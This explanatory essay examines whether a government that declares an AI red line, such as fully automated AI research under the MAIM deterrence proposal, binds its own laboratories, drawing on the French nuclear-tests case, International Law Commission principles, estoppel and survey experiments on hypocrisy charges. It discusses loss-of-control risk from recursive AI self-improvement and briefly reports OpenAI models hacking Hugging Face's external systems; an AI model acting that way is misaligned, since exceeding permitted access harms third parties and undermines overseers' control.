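# Does a state that declares an AI threshold against rivals bind its own laboratories?

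## What an AI threshold declaration is, and whose laboratories are nearest the line

An AI threshold declaration is a government's public statement that it will not tolerate AI development beyond a stated point and that a rival who passes it should expect a hostile response. The point may be a capability, such as hacking into computer networks, or an activity, such as handing AI research over to AI systems. Governments have long issued similar warnings about territory and, above all, nuclear weapons. But the work that might cross an AI threshold happens mostly inside private companies, and the companies closest to the threshold may be based in the country that issues the warning.

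The declarer is the state that announces the threshold. The leading state is the one with laboratories nearest the threshold, and the trailing state is the rival whose laboratories are further from it. Either can be the declarer.

Deterrence makes an action less attractive by attaching a penalty to it. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks from AI, breaks deterrence into parts. A state that wants to stop another from doing something communicates a red line and threatens to respond if the other state crosses it. The threat works only if the other state believes that the deterrer can carry it out and is willing to accept the consequences. In the essay's example, the United States wants to prevent a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. The implicit red line is the start of a large-scale attack, and the threat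 is possible military intervention and severe economic damage.

Declaratory policy is what a government says publicly about when it would act and what it would then do. It can differ from what the government plans or is able to do. A state may announce a line that it cannot police, or be ready to act on a line that it has never mentioned. Examples of declaratory policy include a pledge never to use nuclear weapons first and the American policy of "strategic ambiguity" over Taiwan, which leaves Beijing to guess how the United States would respond.

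### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Much of the argument about AI red lines between states starts from a proposal in *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025). The paper describes a regime it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which great powers threaten to sabotage any rival AI project that looks like a bid for dominance.

Superintelligence is AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state that builds it and keeps control of it may gain a strategic monopoly, with so much military power that its rivals survive only if it lets them. If the state loses control, everyone is in danger, including its rivals. Rival governments have reason to fear both outcomes, and therefore to disable the project before it is complete. Hendrycks and colleagues think the United States and China are already in this position, whether or not either has said so,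 because sabotage is relatively easy and large data centres are hard to protect. The possible responses range from covert interference to open attack and, at the extreme, general hostilities.

The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which an attack by either side would destroy both. The resemblance is only partial. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, points out that nuclear deterrence rests on retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM rests on acting beforehand. This makes the wording of the line more important. A research programme is harder to identify than a missile launch, and a state that acts on poor intelligence may attack another country over harmless work.

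This is largely why Hendrycks and colleagues want the great powers to make their escalation ladders clear. An escalation ladder is a ranked series of responses, from spying at the bottom to broad hostilities at the top. If each side knows how the other ranks its moves, and knows that the other knows, a limited act of sabotage is less likely to look like the start of a war. MIRI adds that a ladder gives the deterred state a chance to back down and lets the deterrer find out whether milder steps are enough. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that signalling helps even against a state determined to race. If the riskiest methods draw the heaviest threats, that state has reason to choose others, and if it decides to protect its project instead, it has less money for research.

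MIRI is not persuaded by MAIM. It lists seven conditions for successful deterrence and finds MAIM weakest on those about the red line: the deterred state must be unable to do the unwanted thing without crossing the line, outsiders must be able to monitor the line, and the deterrer must be able to communicate it clearly. MIRI also expects sabotage to delay a project without stopping it, which would push states towards broader and more dangerous punishments.

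Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence does not need a precise line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and no rival has tested the threat by taking down the power grid. The comparison is weaker for AI development, which takes place on a company's own servers and is harder to notice than a grid failure. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a threat tied to a term as vague as "AGI" (artificial general intelligence, which has no agreed test) would not shape anyone's expectations.

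### The lines on offer

The most definite line that Hendrycks and colleagues propose is intelligence recursion: fully autonomous AI research and development, in which a population of AI systems designs the next generation. They distinguish this from people doing research with AI's help, as they do now. Their illustration is 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human pace. On paper that is the labour of a million researchers, though the copies would have to share a limited number of computers for experiments. Even if this sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of AI development would fit into a year.

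Hendrycks, in a post that MIRI quotes, expects a recursion to take months and to be visible enough for outsiders to disrupt. MIRI objects that the speed-up AI gives researchers rises gradually before a recursion begins, so a laboratory can approach full automation in small steps, none of which looks like the moment to act. By the time the laboratory had indisputably crossed the line, there might be very little time left. MIRI notes that some people find it plausible that a recursion would happen too fast for any response, but Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections give months to years between its start and superintelligence.

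An earlier line, at the capability to automate research, is hard to draw because AI systems are general. A company that trains a better programming model has probably also trained a better AI researcher, whether or not it meant to, and the model's abilities can keep growing after training as people build tools around it. Hendrycks and Khoja would rely on inspection and other forms of verification to support earlier lines with wider safety margins. MIRI sees this as circular, because states are supposed to win inspection rights by threatening a response at the line, but without inspection they cannot tell when a rival has reached it. Spying gives some information, so the problem is perhaps not fully circular, but a government that relied on spying would be acting on a guess about another country's research.

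For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and nonprofits in August and September 2025. They defined a red line for the interviewees as a limit whose crossing should trigger a big response by developers or governments. Twenty of the 25 counted the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The interviewees were split on whether a red line was a good way to deal with that risk.

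Even the supporters thought a threshold would be hard to define. A precise one, such as a benchmark score, becomes a worse measure of the danger over time, while one that describes the danger itself, such as "autonomous self-improvement", is too vague to measure. One researcher at a frontier company expected verification to be "a nightmare". Others worried that a threshold set too early would block useful work and that one set too late would not help when it was needed. One thought that any threshold set now would look "pretty silly" in hindsight. Almost all participants were more comfortable with transparency, such as requiring companies to report how far they had automated their research.

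Field and colleagues invited 182 people, of whom these 25 agreed to take part, so the proportions should not carry much weight. The interviewers also asked about red lines in general and about a treaty, which differs from one government's warning to another. The participants' reasons seem more useful than the count. They describe a difficulty that people inside the laboratories expect to have, and a foreign government would see much less than those people do.

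An appendix to *Superintelligence Strategy*, which MIRI quotes, lists two more critical capabilities, highly sophisticated cyberattack and expert-level virology. The interviews did not cover these, but they seem similarly hard to specify. Somebody has to decide what counts as highly sophisticated, and skill at finding weaknesses in software is useful for repairing it as well as exploiting it. According to MIRI, developers have also been unable to predict how good their next model will be at this. A company could train a general-purpose model and find out only by testing it whether it had crossed the threshold.

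In virology, whether the leading laboratories have already crossed the line depends on what "expert-level" means. In March 2025 Hendrycks and colleagues wrote that some leading systems without bioweapons safeguards already exceeded expert performance on numerous virology benchmarks. If "expert-level" refers to tests of that kind, the leading laboratories had crossed the line before it was proposed. Written tests are weak evidence, however, if the term refers to practical help with laboratory work. A state declaring a threshold would also have to say which version of a model it meant, since a system might be over the line without its safeguards while its public version is under it.

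MIRI would prefer to draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centres. Both are physical, so outsiders can observe them. MIRI acknowledges that such a line would delay some of AI's benefits, because it is meant to forestall advanced AI altogether.

Computing power is easier to measure than autonomy, but it is only a loose guide to what a model can do. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a correlation of over 95% between the computing power used to train a model and its benchmark performance. A table from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, shows that the exceptions can be very large. Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model from January 2026, scores 148.2 on Epoch's capability index, and Grok 4, an American model from July 2025, scores 147.4. Epoch estimates that training took 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations for Kimi K2.5 and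 5 × 10²⁶ for Grok 4, about 86 times as many, though it labels the Grok figure speculative. If those estimates are roughly right, a ceiling set between the two would have blocked the American model but allowed a Chinese model of similar capability.

### Who is nearest

Based on the published evidence, the United States is the leading state, at least for the recursion line. How far ahead it is depends a lot on the measure used.

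The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier of that index since 2023 has come from the United States, and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months. The gap has ranged from four to fourteen months, so the average is a poor guide to its size on any given day.

A later Epoch estimate, which Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson published in May 2026, compares open-weight models with closed ones. Developers release the trained parameters of open-weight models for others to run and keep those of closed models to themselves. Since January 2026 the best open models have lagged the best closed ones by four months on average, or 8 points on the index, a gap Epoch AI likens to the step from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. A government would be misusing the estimate if it took four months as its lead over a rival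 state. Several of the strongest open models are Chinese, but Google and OpenAI have released open models too, and Alibaba offers some of its models only as a service. The lag also varies with the test, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page gives about seven months for reasoning about furniture assembly from photographs.

Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI, 2026) uses a measure that makes the countries look closer. In the Arena ratings, where people vote on models' answers, Anthropic had 1,503 points in March 2026, followed by xAI, Google and OpenAI, then Alibaba at 1,449 and DeepSeek at 1,424. Under the Elo formula used in chess, the 54-point gap between Anthropic and Alibaba means that voters would prefer Anthropic's answer about 58 times in 100. According to the Stanford report, as quoted by Business Today (2026), the performance gap between the two countries "has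 effectively closed", and their models have traded the lead several times since early 2025.

That is hard to reconcile with Epoch's finding that the frontier has been American throughout. Part of the explanation may be that voters can be content with either of two answers that differ widely in technical depth. Epoch's index is probably the better guide for a threshold that concerns AI research, but neither measure tests whether a model can run a research programme.

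Both measures also depend mainly on models that outsiders can use, and the models that matter most for recursion may not be among them. Of the 20 participants who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer, half expected companies to keep research-capable models for internal use, and a fifth expected public release. (The study's abstract gives a higher figure, with 17 of 25 expecting such systems to be increasingly reserved for companies or governments.) Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that measuring this requires evidence from inside the companies.

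Anthropic has begun to publish figures on how much of its AI research and development is done by AI. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the share that its model Claude "leads" rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. The scale used, developed by Epoch AI, runs from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, to AL5, where it works with no human in the loop. "Leads" is AL4, where the AI completes most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic says none of the work it measured had reached AL5.

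The rise is steep, but Anthropic could bring all of its research to AL4 and still have a person supervising every task, so 26% does not mean a quarter of the way to a recursion. The company also made the measurement itself, using Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports the company's acknowledgment that laboratories have no standard method for measurements of this kind and that using AI to evaluate work produced by AI carries risk. The index provides no information about China, and a comparison would require a Chinese laboratory to publish the same count, made in the same way.

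OpenAI is also working towards automated research and posted an update on the effort in early September 2026, according to Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. But an American company's account of its own progress, whether OpenAI's or Anthropic's, cannot show how far a laboratory in Beijing or Hangzhou has got with the same work.

American companies may be even closer to a threshold defined by cyber capability. Ghaffary also reports that OpenAI paused some training after it found that its models had hacked the external systems of Hugging Face, an AI startup. The incident doesn't measure how capable those models are, and it is little evidence of what Chinese models could do in the same setting.

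### From a warning to a limit

It is less clear whether any government has publicly declared such a threshold. In April 2025 MIRI was still asking why states did not already threaten one another over AI progress, beyond restricting exports. In September 2025 Hendrycks and Khoja acknowledged that the world did not yet widely regard building superintelligence as a grave escalation. Neither names a government that had declared a threshold, but this evidence stops in September 2025 and cannot show whether one has done so since.

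Scientists have been more willing to commit themselves. Field and colleagues cite a statement from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings among researchers, that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval, but the statement does not bind any state.

In September 2026, President Trump dismissed fears about AI's risks as "a hoax" and rejected the idea of new rules, Ghaffary reports. But a government that refuses to restrain its own companies can still warn a rival against doing the same research. The Chinese government could do the same if its laboratories took the lead.

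A government issues such a warning to foreigners, but the laboratories closest to the line may be under its own jurisdiction. If the declaration makes it harder for the government to let those laboratories cross the line, it also binds the government itself.

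## When a limit set for a rival also applies to the state that sets it

A government that wants to warn a rival off fully automated AI research can word the warning in several ways, and some of them oblige it to much more than others. Suppose that everyone agrees on what counts as fully automated. The government could then issue any of these declarations, whose wording is invented:

- One-sided: "We will not tolerate fully automated AI research by our rivals, and we will act to stop it."
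- Symmetric: "No state may carry out fully automated AI research. We will not permit it in our own country, and we will act to stop it elsewhere."
- Conditional: "We will not permit fully automated AI research in our own country for as long as our rivals do not permit it in theirs."
- A danger statement: "Fully automated AI research endangers every country."

As worded, a one-sided declaration commits the declaring state only to act against others. It implies that the research is serious enough to justify a hostile response, but doesn't specify whether the problem is the research itself or the rival doing it. The rival can fairly quote the threat and ask for the reason behind it, but not claim that the declaring state promised to hold back too. The declaring state could settle the matter by adding an exemption, such as "research under our own safeguards is a separate question", but everyone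 would then know that it might do what it forbids others to do.

The symmetric declaration contains an explicit promise that a rival can quote in full. The words "No state may" already cover the declarer by implication, but a government lawyer could call them an opinion about how states should behave. In the next sentence, the declarer promises not to "permit" the research. A state that promised only not to carry out the research could point out that no government agency was doing any, while a private company did it instead. By promising not to permit it, the government takes responsibility for its companies as well, and implies that it knows enough about their work to stop them.

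The conditional declaration makes the same promise, but the rival can hold the declarer to it only until the rival itself crosses the line. The wording leaves open who decides whether that has happened, so a declarer might release itself by claiming to have found a secret project. A rival's decision to automate its research would not make the declarer's own research any safer, so a declarer that would follow the rival across the line must think that falling behind is worse than the added danger.

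The danger statement contains neither a promise nor a threat, so a state could fully stand by it and still automate its own research the next day. But "every country" includes the state that made the statement, with no exception for research at home. A rival can fairly quote it as that state's assessment of what its own laboratories are trying to do, but not as a promise to stop them.

### The reason given for the line

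Governments usually give reasons for their threats, and a reason can apply to more states than the threat does. Suppose a state that declares a threshold only against its rivals adds "because an uncontrolled system endangers all states". The threat still applies only to rivals, but the reason concerns what may happen when AI systems design their successors, whichever country the computers are in. If it is a good reason for stopping the rivals' laboratories, it is also a reason for stopping the state's own.

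If the declaring state instead adds "because this rival would use the result for aggression", its reason concerns the rival's intentions. The state can believe this, act on it and let its own companies continue without contradicting itself.

Hendrycks and colleagues use both kinds of reason in their argument for deterrence, since they expect rivals to fear a state's dominance as well as its loss of control. The fear of dominance would apply to any state that got far enough ahead, not just to one aggressive government. But that fear alone does not bind the state that declares the threshold, because a state has no cause to fear its own dominance.

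The argument about aggression is weaker if the main danger is loss of control. A government can use an AI system for aggression only if it controls the system. If it loses control, its intentions stop mattering, even if they were good.

The risk of aggression is a weaker reason to treat a rival's project differently from the declarer's own when loss of control is more likely. Let q be the chance that fully automated research ends in loss of control, and let a be the chance that a rival which keeps control uses the result for aggression. The declarer's chance of disaster is q + (1 − q)a from the rival's project and q from its own, so the risk of aggression adds only (1 − q)a. If a is 50% and q is 10%, the rival's project carries a 55% chance of disaster and the declarer's own carries 10%. If q is 90%, the figures are 95% and 90%. These inputs are only illustrations, and the calculation treats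 the two disasters as equally bad, which if anything overstates the importance of aggression.

Aggression may therefore still be a reason to fear the rival's project more, but it does not make the declaring state's own project safe. Hendrycks and colleagues expect loss of control to be "highly likely and the default" if people start a full-throttle recursion, in which case the two projects would differ little. Even a 10% risk is too high by the standard they recommend. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton put the acceptable risk of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million, and 10% is more than 30,000 times that.

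A declarer has two fairly good replies. The first is that its own laboratories are more careful, so q is lower at home. This is coherent, but it turns a ban on an activity into a safety standard, and a rival that met the standard could go ahead. The claim would also be hard to prove. Hendrycks and colleagues think current safeguards have limited reliability, and that nobody can repeatedly test the later stages of a recursion at scale without risking the disaster itself.

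The other reply is to admit the danger and argue that losing the race would be worse. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this with the Cold War phrase "Better dead than Red", and they think officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control for this reason. A government that reasons this way can call the research dangerous to everyone and still do it, but it cannot consistently say that no state should run the risk. The argument that the stated danger also limits the state itself therefore needs another premise, that a state should not do what endangers everyone. Most audiences will probably assume this premise, but a statement of the danger does not contain it.

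Anyone who wants a threshold mainly to prevent loss of control, and accepts that this risk is real, ends up with one that binds their own state as well as its rivals. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) start from the premise that nobody, regulators included, knows how to align advanced AI with human values. Their draft agreement, written at MIRI, would halt AI development before anyone builds systems that could automate AI research, and would apply to the United States and China alike. It would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations. They estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about four times that and gpt-oss-120B, an American one, about five times, so a new run on the scale of either would break the rule.

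Scher and colleagues also give a practical reason for covering everyone. They think that if the United States paused alone, it might gain around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. They acknowledge that their agreement would give up the American lead and that the political will for it does not yet exist.

Hendrycks and colleagues share much of the worry about loss of control, but they do not think states will restrain themselves in return for restraint by others. Armed forces want the capabilities that a moratorium would stop, and without verification each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. Under MAIM, other states' threats also limit the declarer's laboratories, but the declarer has promised nothing. A state's reason for declaring a threshold can therefore apply to its own laboratories without committing the state to respect that threshold. Such a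 commitment requires a promise, and international law has rules about when a promise of this kind is binding.

### The French nuclear tests

States usually take on legal duties by treaty, but a state can also bind itself by a public statement that nobody else has signed or accepted. The leading authority is the International Court of Justice's *Nuclear Tests* (1974), which concerns a state's statements about its own weapons programme.

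In May 1973 Australia asked the International Court of Justice to order France to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere over the South Pacific, complaining that fallout was reaching Australian territory. France maintained that the fallout was negligible and the tests lawful, but it did not appear in the case. In June the Court issued an interim order that France should avoid tests that deposited fallout on Australia, but France held two more series of tests after that.

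Then French officials began to describe the tests as nearly over. On 8 June 1974 the President's office announced that France would be able to move to underground explosions after that summer's series. A note to New Zealand two days later said that the atmospheric tests would be the last "in the normal course of events". In July the President told a press conference that this round would be the last. In August the defence minister said on television that the government had done its best to ensure this, and in September the foreign minister told the United Nations General Assembly that France was preparing to test underground. In October the defence minister said that there would be no atmospheric tests in 1975, and he acknowledged, when someone pointed it out, that he had not added "in the normal course of events".

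Australia's attorney-general did not think this amounted to a promise. He distinguished a plan to test underground from an assurance that France would never test in the atmosphere again, and told the Australian Senate that Australia had no legal protection. But the International Court of Justice treated the statements as a whole and held that France had legally bound itself to end atmospheric tests in the South Pacific. Australia therefore had what it wanted, and there was no dispute left to decide. The vote was nine to six, according to the case summary *Nuclear Tests Case (Australia v France)*.

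In reaching its decision, the Court said that a state's public declaration binds it if the state intends to be bound. The declaration may be oral or written, and other states need not give anything in return or even reply. The Court added that courts should read such declarations restrictively because they limit a state's freedom, but that the state may not reconsider them at will.

France may not have meant to bind itself in law. Finding that it did allowed the Court to close a case against an absent defendant without deciding whether the tests were lawful, and the state meant to benefit from the promise had denied receiving one. Still, the judgment suggests that a government can bind itself less formally than it expects, even through statements at a press conference.

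France never accepted that its tests were dangerous. It said it was moving them underground because its technology had advanced enough to allow it. That reason gave nobody an argument that France ought to stop, but France was still legally bound because it had promised to. The danger statement gives everyone a reason why the state making it ought to stop, but it doesn't legally bind that state because it contains no promise to do so.

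### Intent, clarity and authority

The International Law Commission (2006), a United Nations body of legal experts, drew ten Guiding Principles on unilateral declarations from the judgment and later practice. The principles are guidance and lack the force of a treaty. According to an earlier Commission document, some members had argued that such acts were too varied to codify and preferred principles that would help states without laying down rules.

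A declaration can bind a state only if it shows that the state intends to be bound, which the Commission would judge from the content, the circumstances and the reactions of other states. The declaration must also be clear and specific. If its scope is doubtful, the reader should interpret it narrowly and give most weight to the text. The speaker must also have the authority to commit the state. Heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers have this authority by virtue of their office, and a government may authorise other officials within their own fields. The chief executive of an AI company holds no such office, so a company's pledge to stay below a threshold would not bind the country where it is based unless the government adopted it.

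A declaration may bind a state internationally even if it is invalid under the state's own law. The Commission describes a note in which a Colombian foreign minister recognised Venezuela's sovereignty over the Los Monjes islands. Colombian law later nullified the note because he lacked the authority to make such a commitment, but Colombia has not challenged its validity internationally. A president who declared a symmetric limit on AI research without consulting the legislature might similarly leave the state with an international duty that its own law did not recognise.

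By these tests, a one-sided declaration does not legally oblige the state that makes it to stay below the threshold. The state shows an intention to restrict its rival, but not itself. Its silence about its own laboratories is at best ambiguous, and a restrictive reading resolves that ambiguity in the state's favour. Adding "because an uncontrolled system endangers all states" does not create a duty, because an explanation of a threat is not a clear and specific undertaking.

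The declaration does not oblige the rival either, because under the Commission's ninth principle, one state's declaration creates no obligations for another unless the other clearly accepts them. A state that still hopes its declaration will become a general rule has one encouraging precedent. In 1945 President Truman claimed rights for the United States over its continental shelf. Other states made similar claims, and within about thirteen years the doctrine was in a treaty. An AI limit seems much less likely to spread that way, because coastal states that copied Truman gained rights over their own shelves, while states that copied an AI limit would be restricting themselves. If it did spread, it would presumably do so as a rule for every state, including the one that first declared it.

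The symmetric declaration might well create a legal duty. A head of government who announced it publicly would clearly have the authority to bind the state, and "we will not permit it in our own country" is a statement about the state's own future conduct, as France's statements on nuclear testing were. The remaining doubt would be whether the government intended to be bound. It could probably avoid an obligation by saying in the same speech that it was describing its policy and accepting no legal duty. The declaration might also bind the government to less than its audience supposed. France's undertaking covered tests in the atmosphere, so France could still test bombs underground. Similarly, a promise not to permit fully automated research would, on a narrow reading, let a laboratory automate everything except one person's supervision.

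A conditional declaration can also bind the state that makes it, as long as the condition holds. The declarer's duty would end if the rival crossed the line, since the text provides for that, but not merely because the declarer changed its mind. In deciding whether a withdrawal is arbitrary, the Commission would consider any terms about revocation, how far other states had relied on the promise, and whether circumstances had fundamentally changed. A declarer might argue that a sudden advance in AI was such a change, but this would be less convincing if the declaration had been about the dangers of sudden advances.

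The danger statement alone creates no duty, but it could contribute to one. The Commission notes that a commitment can emerge from a series of statements with the same general thrust, even if none would have bound the state alone. For example, a president might call the research a danger to every country, a foreign minister might tell the United Nations that responsible states will not do it, and a technology minister might then announce that no domestic laboratory will do it. Together these begin to resemble the French statements, although any duty would rest mainly on the technology minister's announcement.

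Courts have usually been harder to persuade than they were in 1974. In 1986, the International Court of Justice considered unilateral declarations in two cases, one between Nicaragua and the United States and the other between Burkina Faso and Mali, and found no sign of a legal undertaking in either. The Court was also unpersuaded in *Obligation to Negotiate Access* (2018), in which landlocked Bolivia argued that Chile had obliged itself over many decades to negotiate Bolivia's access to the Pacific. Chile agreed that a unilateral declaration can bind a state that clearly intends to be bound, but denied having had that intention.

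Bolivia could quote a 1975 declaration in which its president and Chile's undertook to "continue the dialogue" on vital issues, including Bolivia's lack of a coast. It could also quote a Chilean representative who told other American states in 1979 that Chile had always been willing to negotiate. The Court regarded the declaration as a political document and found that Chile's own statements created no obligation either. A state that declares an AI threshold and says it is "willing to discuss" limits on its own laboratories has probably promised no more than Chile did.

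### Estoppel

Bolivia's estoppel argument also failed. Estoppel prevents a state from going back on what it has said or done when another state has relied on it and would suffer from the change. It overlaps with the law of unilateral declarations, since both protect trust, but it depends on what the other state was led to do rather than on what the declaring state intended. The International Law Commission admits that in practice it is often difficult to tell which of the two explains why a state's conduct has legal effects. A United Nations summary of the Commission's work lists estoppel and silence among the principles that can modify some acts of states.

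To use estoppel against a state that declares an AI threshold, a rival would need a clear statement about what the declarer's own laboratories would do. It would also have to show that it relied on the statement and was led "detrimentally to change position or suffer some prejudice", a phrase the Commission quotes from a 1984 judgment. A rival that closed a research programme because of a one-sided threat has certainly suffered, but it gave way to a threat about its own conduct and did not rely on any assurance about the declarer's. Reliance on a danger statement would also be hard to show, because such a statement is an opinion about the research and leaves each state to decide how to respond.

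The conditional declaration may give the rival its best case, because it practically invites the rival to hold back and states what the rival can expect in return. If the rival holds back and the declarer's laboratories then cross the threshold, the rival could easily describe its loss, but proving it would be harder. The rival would have to show that it could have automated its research and chose not to, which would probably require revealing a lot about a secret programme.

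### What the law leaves open

One objection is that states routinely forbid others to do what they do themselves, and the law lets them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty allows five states nuclear weapons that it denies to the rest. Even Australia, which brought the case against France, had earlier approved British and American atmospheric tests and taken part in them, according to a note in Bishop's digest of the case. The Court did not rule on whether the French tests were lawful, so it never had to decide whether this history weakened Australia's claim. On this view, a state that threatens a rival over automated research while its own companies pursue the same research is behaving normally.

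This seems right as an account of the law. No general rule requires a state to follow the standards it sets for others. Even if a good reason for the limit also applies to the declaring state's own laboratories, that reason alone does not create a duty. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is a poor precedent for a one-sided AI declaration, though, because the states without nuclear weapons accepted its unequal terms when they joined. The target of an AI warning has made no such agreement and has no duty to obey the warning.

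Even a binding promise may be hard to enforce. Australia could sue France only because it could point to a basis for the Court's jurisdiction. It relied on a 1928 treaty and on declarations in which both states had accepted the Court's authority. A rival would need something similar to sue a declarer over its laboratories. In most cases, the rival would probably have to complain to other governments instead, and the consequences for the declarer of crossing its own threshold would depend on how much those governments and the declarer's own public cared about the inconsistency.

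## How charges of hypocrisy work, and what they cost

A government that lets its laboratories cross a line it has drawn for others may face two different complaints. If it promised to stay below the line, it has broken its word and incurs an audience cost, which is the political or reputational damage from not doing what it publicly said it would do. If it only told others to stay below the line, it has applied a double standard and incurs a hypocrisy cost, which is the support or influence a state loses by asking more of others than of itself.

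The complaint a rival can make depends on the type of declaration. A one-sided declaration contains no promise that the declarer's laboratories could break, but if they are already doing the work or openly preparing to, the government can be accused of hypocrisy from the day it makes the declaration. A symmetric declaration protects the government from that charge as long as it keeps its promise. If it doesn't, rivals can accuse it of both hypocrisy and breaking its promise. A conditional declaration is the hardest to call hypocritical, because the declarer asks for no more than it offers.

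The remedies differ too. A government cannot undo a broken promise, but it can end a double standard, either by holding its own laboratories to the threshold or by no longer demanding that the rival respect it. Only the first option binds the government itself. Evidence that hypocrisy harms a government is therefore not enough to show that it slows any country's laboratories, since the government may prefer to drop the threat.

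### How an inconsistency becomes a cost

In May 2021 Belarus forced a Ryanair passenger plane to land in Minsk, where police arrested a dissident who was on board. The United States and the European Union condemned the act and threatened sanctions. Russia's foreign ministry defended Belarus by pointing out that in 2013 the United States had forced the Bolivian president's plane to land in Vienna in an attempt to arrest the intelligence leaker Edward Snowden. *The Diplomacy of Whataboutism and US Foreign Policy Attitudes* (Chow and Levin 2024) uses the case to introduce whataboutism, the tactic of answering criticism by accusing the critic of a similar fault. Russia's reply challenged Washington's right to complain without showing that Belarus had behaved well.

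If the United States announced sanctions because a Chinese laboratory had handed its research over to AI systems, Beijing could answer that American laboratories were doing the same. The argument would then be partly about American laboratories. If the sanctions depended on other countries to keep advanced chips out of China, those countries would have a reason, or at least an excuse, to stay out of the dispute. Something similar happened over Ukraine. According to *Whataboutism in International Law* (Lieblich, 2024), Russia's complaints of Western double standards have had some effect in the Global South, at least on sanctions and the International Criminal Court's arrest warrant for President Putin.

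Voters in the declaring state may also become less willing to support the punishment. Chow and Levin suggest several reasons. Voters may learn something about their own country from the rival's reply. They may decide that their government is the wrong one to act, or suspect that its stated reason is not the real one. People who think their country is unusually upright may conclude that the act cannot be so bad if it does the same.

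That last reaction would be especially awkward for an AI threshold, because the usual reason for the threshold is that the research is dangerous. Lieblich gives the example of a doctor who smokes while urging a patient to quit. The habit doesn't make smoking safer, but the patient may wonder whether the doctor really believes the advice. A government that calls automated research a threat to humanity while its own companies pursue it invites the same doubt. The doubt may be mistaken, because the doctor may be addicted and the government may think that losing the race would be worse than running the risk. But outsiders would find it hard to tell whether the government believes its own warning or is bluffing.

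### What American voters did

Chow and Levin tested the tactic on 2,452 American adults in August and September 2021. Each participant read two invented stories set in 2027. In one, a foreign government had secretly given $60 million to a candidate in the French presidential election. In the other, a foreign government was holding refugees in violent, overcrowded camps and planned to deport them. The foreign country was Russia, Turkey or Germany, chosen at random. In each story the United States criticised the country and promised to punish it.

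Participants then read the accused country's response, also chosen at random. The country declined to comment, denied the charge, or accused the United States of double standards. This last response cited a recent American misdeed of the same kind, an old one of the same kind, or an unrelated one, the torture of terrorism suspects. In the election story, for example, the recent and old versions both said that the United States had interfered in at least 23 elections, either since 2000 or between 1946 and 1959. Participants also read that independent fact-checkers had confirmed the accusation against the United States.

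The table shows the change in each answer, in percentage points, compared with "no comment".

| American misdeed cited | Approval of US behaviour | Support for sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| Similar and recent | −18 | −10 |
| Similar but decades old | −13 | −9 |
| Unrelated | −7 | No significant change |

Participants seem to have cared whether the United States was guilty of the same thing it was condemning, rather than about its misdeeds in general, since torture is hardly a lesser wrong than paying for somebody's election campaign. How long ago a misdeed happened mattered less than how similar it was, especially for sanctions, where old and recent misdeeds had almost the same effect.

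Chow and Levin expected the reply to work better when it came from a friendly country, but they found little sign of this. Approval fell by 21 points and support for sanctions by 12 when the accused country was Russia, and by 22 and 8 when it was Germany. The effect seemed smaller for Turkey, but only in the refugee story, perhaps because participants already knew about Turkey's part in the Syrian refugee crisis. The speaker's identity may matter little because the reply is about the listeners' own country, and listeners who can check the claim or already believe it don't need to trust the speaker.

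The researchers also asked participants whether the American criticism reflected a genuine commitment to democracy or human rights. Loss of belief in that commitment accounted for nearly 32% of the fall in approval. Doubt that the United States was the right country to police such behaviour accounted for about 12%, and a sense that the two countries were morally equivalent accounted for about 5%. These shares depend on causal assumptions, and the three attitudes probably overlap. Still, suspicion of the government's motives seems to have lowered approval more than any new tolerance for the foreign misdeed did.

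In January 2022 Chow and Levin ran a further experiment with 3,200 adults in which the American government responded to the accusation. The government dismissed it as a distraction, claimed to have reviewed and corrected its conduct, or offered a justification. The justification in the election story was that American interference served to protect democracy, and in the refugee story that the United States gives more humanitarian aid than any other country and has resettled over 3.3 million refugees since 1975.

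None of the answers made a significant difference in the election story. In the refugee story, the justification recovered 8 points of approval and the claim of reform recovered 11. Chow and Levin think Americans may give their government more credit on human rights than on national security. Another possibility is that the successful answers were more concrete. The claim of reform in the refugee story mentioned an investigation and improvements at the Mexican border, while the one in the election story offered a review and a commitment to democratic values. If so, a government accused of hypocrisy over AI would do better to describe something it had done about its laboratories than to restate its principles.

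### What third countries made of an accusation

Audiences outside the United States also matter. In *Persuasion and Backlash from International Law in Global Swing States*, Chaudoin and Lim (2025) surveyed 6,742 people in India, Indonesia, Turkey and South Africa in October 2024. They chose these countries because none is firmly aligned with the West or its adversaries, so their support for a punishment can't be assumed.

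All participants read that Russia had invaded Ukraine in 2022. Some also read that the United States had accused Russian leaders of war crimes, and others read the same accusation from the International Criminal Court. On average, people who read the American accusation thought war crimes less likely, and were less inclined to support measures such as sanctions, than people who read no accusation. The court's accusation had little average effect on belief in Russian guilt.

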